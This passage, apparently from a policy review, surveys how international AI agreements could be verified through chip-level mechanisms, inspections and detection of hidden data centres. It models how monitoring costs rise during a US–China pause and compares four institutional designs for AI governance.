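Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most, such as chips that reliably count their own calculations, are among the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, the features would be common between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, China may make more of its own advanced chips, which would make it harder to get every maker to include the features.

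Physical inspection is possible now, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site visits as established but invasive. It also describes a newer check that estimates a chip's location without a visit, based on how quickly the chip responds to trusted servers.

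Verification is weakest at finding secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. The largest sites are hard to conceal, but detection gets much harder as sites get smaller, and developers need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of ability. The chip monitoring described in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also cannot rule out research on chips that inspectors do not know about.

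Detection also has to come early enough for the other country to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that good verification would make an agreement more stable, because a cheater would find it harder to build a large lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) shows why this protection may not last during a pause.

In Gan's example, two countries stop improving their models but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. One country starts six months behind. If it cheats at the beginning, it needs 12 months to catch up, partly because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If it cheats after two years, the extra computing power cuts this to less than six months. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so both sides have to spend more on monitoring.

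After almost 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. Gan bases these figures on assumptions and does not present them as forecasts. They still point to a problem for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause for five years, because halving the cost of monitoring would sustain an agreement for only a little over half that time.

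Verification can also do harm. Inspectors might steal trade secrets or learn about military projects, and chips that someone can switch off remotely would give their makers' governments great power over other countries. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. That would help, but a government would still have to trust equipment it may not have built.

### Four designs

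Natorski cites a review that found 47 proposals for institutions. Most choices concern who takes part and what participants can do to those who don't.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A universal body | Every country has a say, so the rules are easier to accept | Slow, and weak if the leading AI powers refuse to join |
| A club of willing states | Members can act quickly and limit trade with outsiders | Rivals may see it as an attempt to hold them back |
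| A US–China deal | Only two governments have to agree | Other countries have no say, and nobody stands above the two to punish a violation |
| Common technical standards | Experts can update them, and laws and contracts can refer to them | They cannot force a developer to hold back a dangerous model |

A universal body is best at gathering evidence and hearing from countries that cannot build frontier models. It is poorly suited to setting strict limits, because a text that nearly 200 governments can accept tends to require little of any of them. CSIS made this point about the resolution that established the UN's Dialogue, and added that meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads in the technology.

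A club can impose the penalty in the game if its members have a market or a technology that outsiders want. The EU and Britain have large markets, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips. But Hatz's review warns that clubs can deepen the divide between countries with the technology and those without it. A club would be fairer, and probably larger, if any country that met its standards could join and poorer countries got help meeting them, as under the Montreal Protocol.

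A deal between the United States and China would cover about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. It would need the fewest signatures, but each side's only real way to punish a violation would be to abandon the deal. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) judged that talks up to early 2025 had produced modest results and recommended bringing more technical experts into informal meetings. Since then, the two governments have agreed on an incident channel, which requires much less of them than inspections would.

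Some researchers have revived a more radical idea from the 1940s, an international monopoly on the most dangerous work. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) note that a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than checking every country's developers, though it might erode national sovereignty. They think it is too soon to say whether a monopoly, a verification agreement or a ban on spreading the technology is most feasible.

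Governments can also combine designs. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects several overlapping bodies instead of a single institution and warns that their rules could conflict. In one practical combination, technical experts would write the tests, the United States and China would adopt them for their own developers, and a wider club would require them for access to its markets. Each part would have some value even if the others failed. For example, some national institutes already test models together, so they could agree on what to measure without waiting for a treaty.
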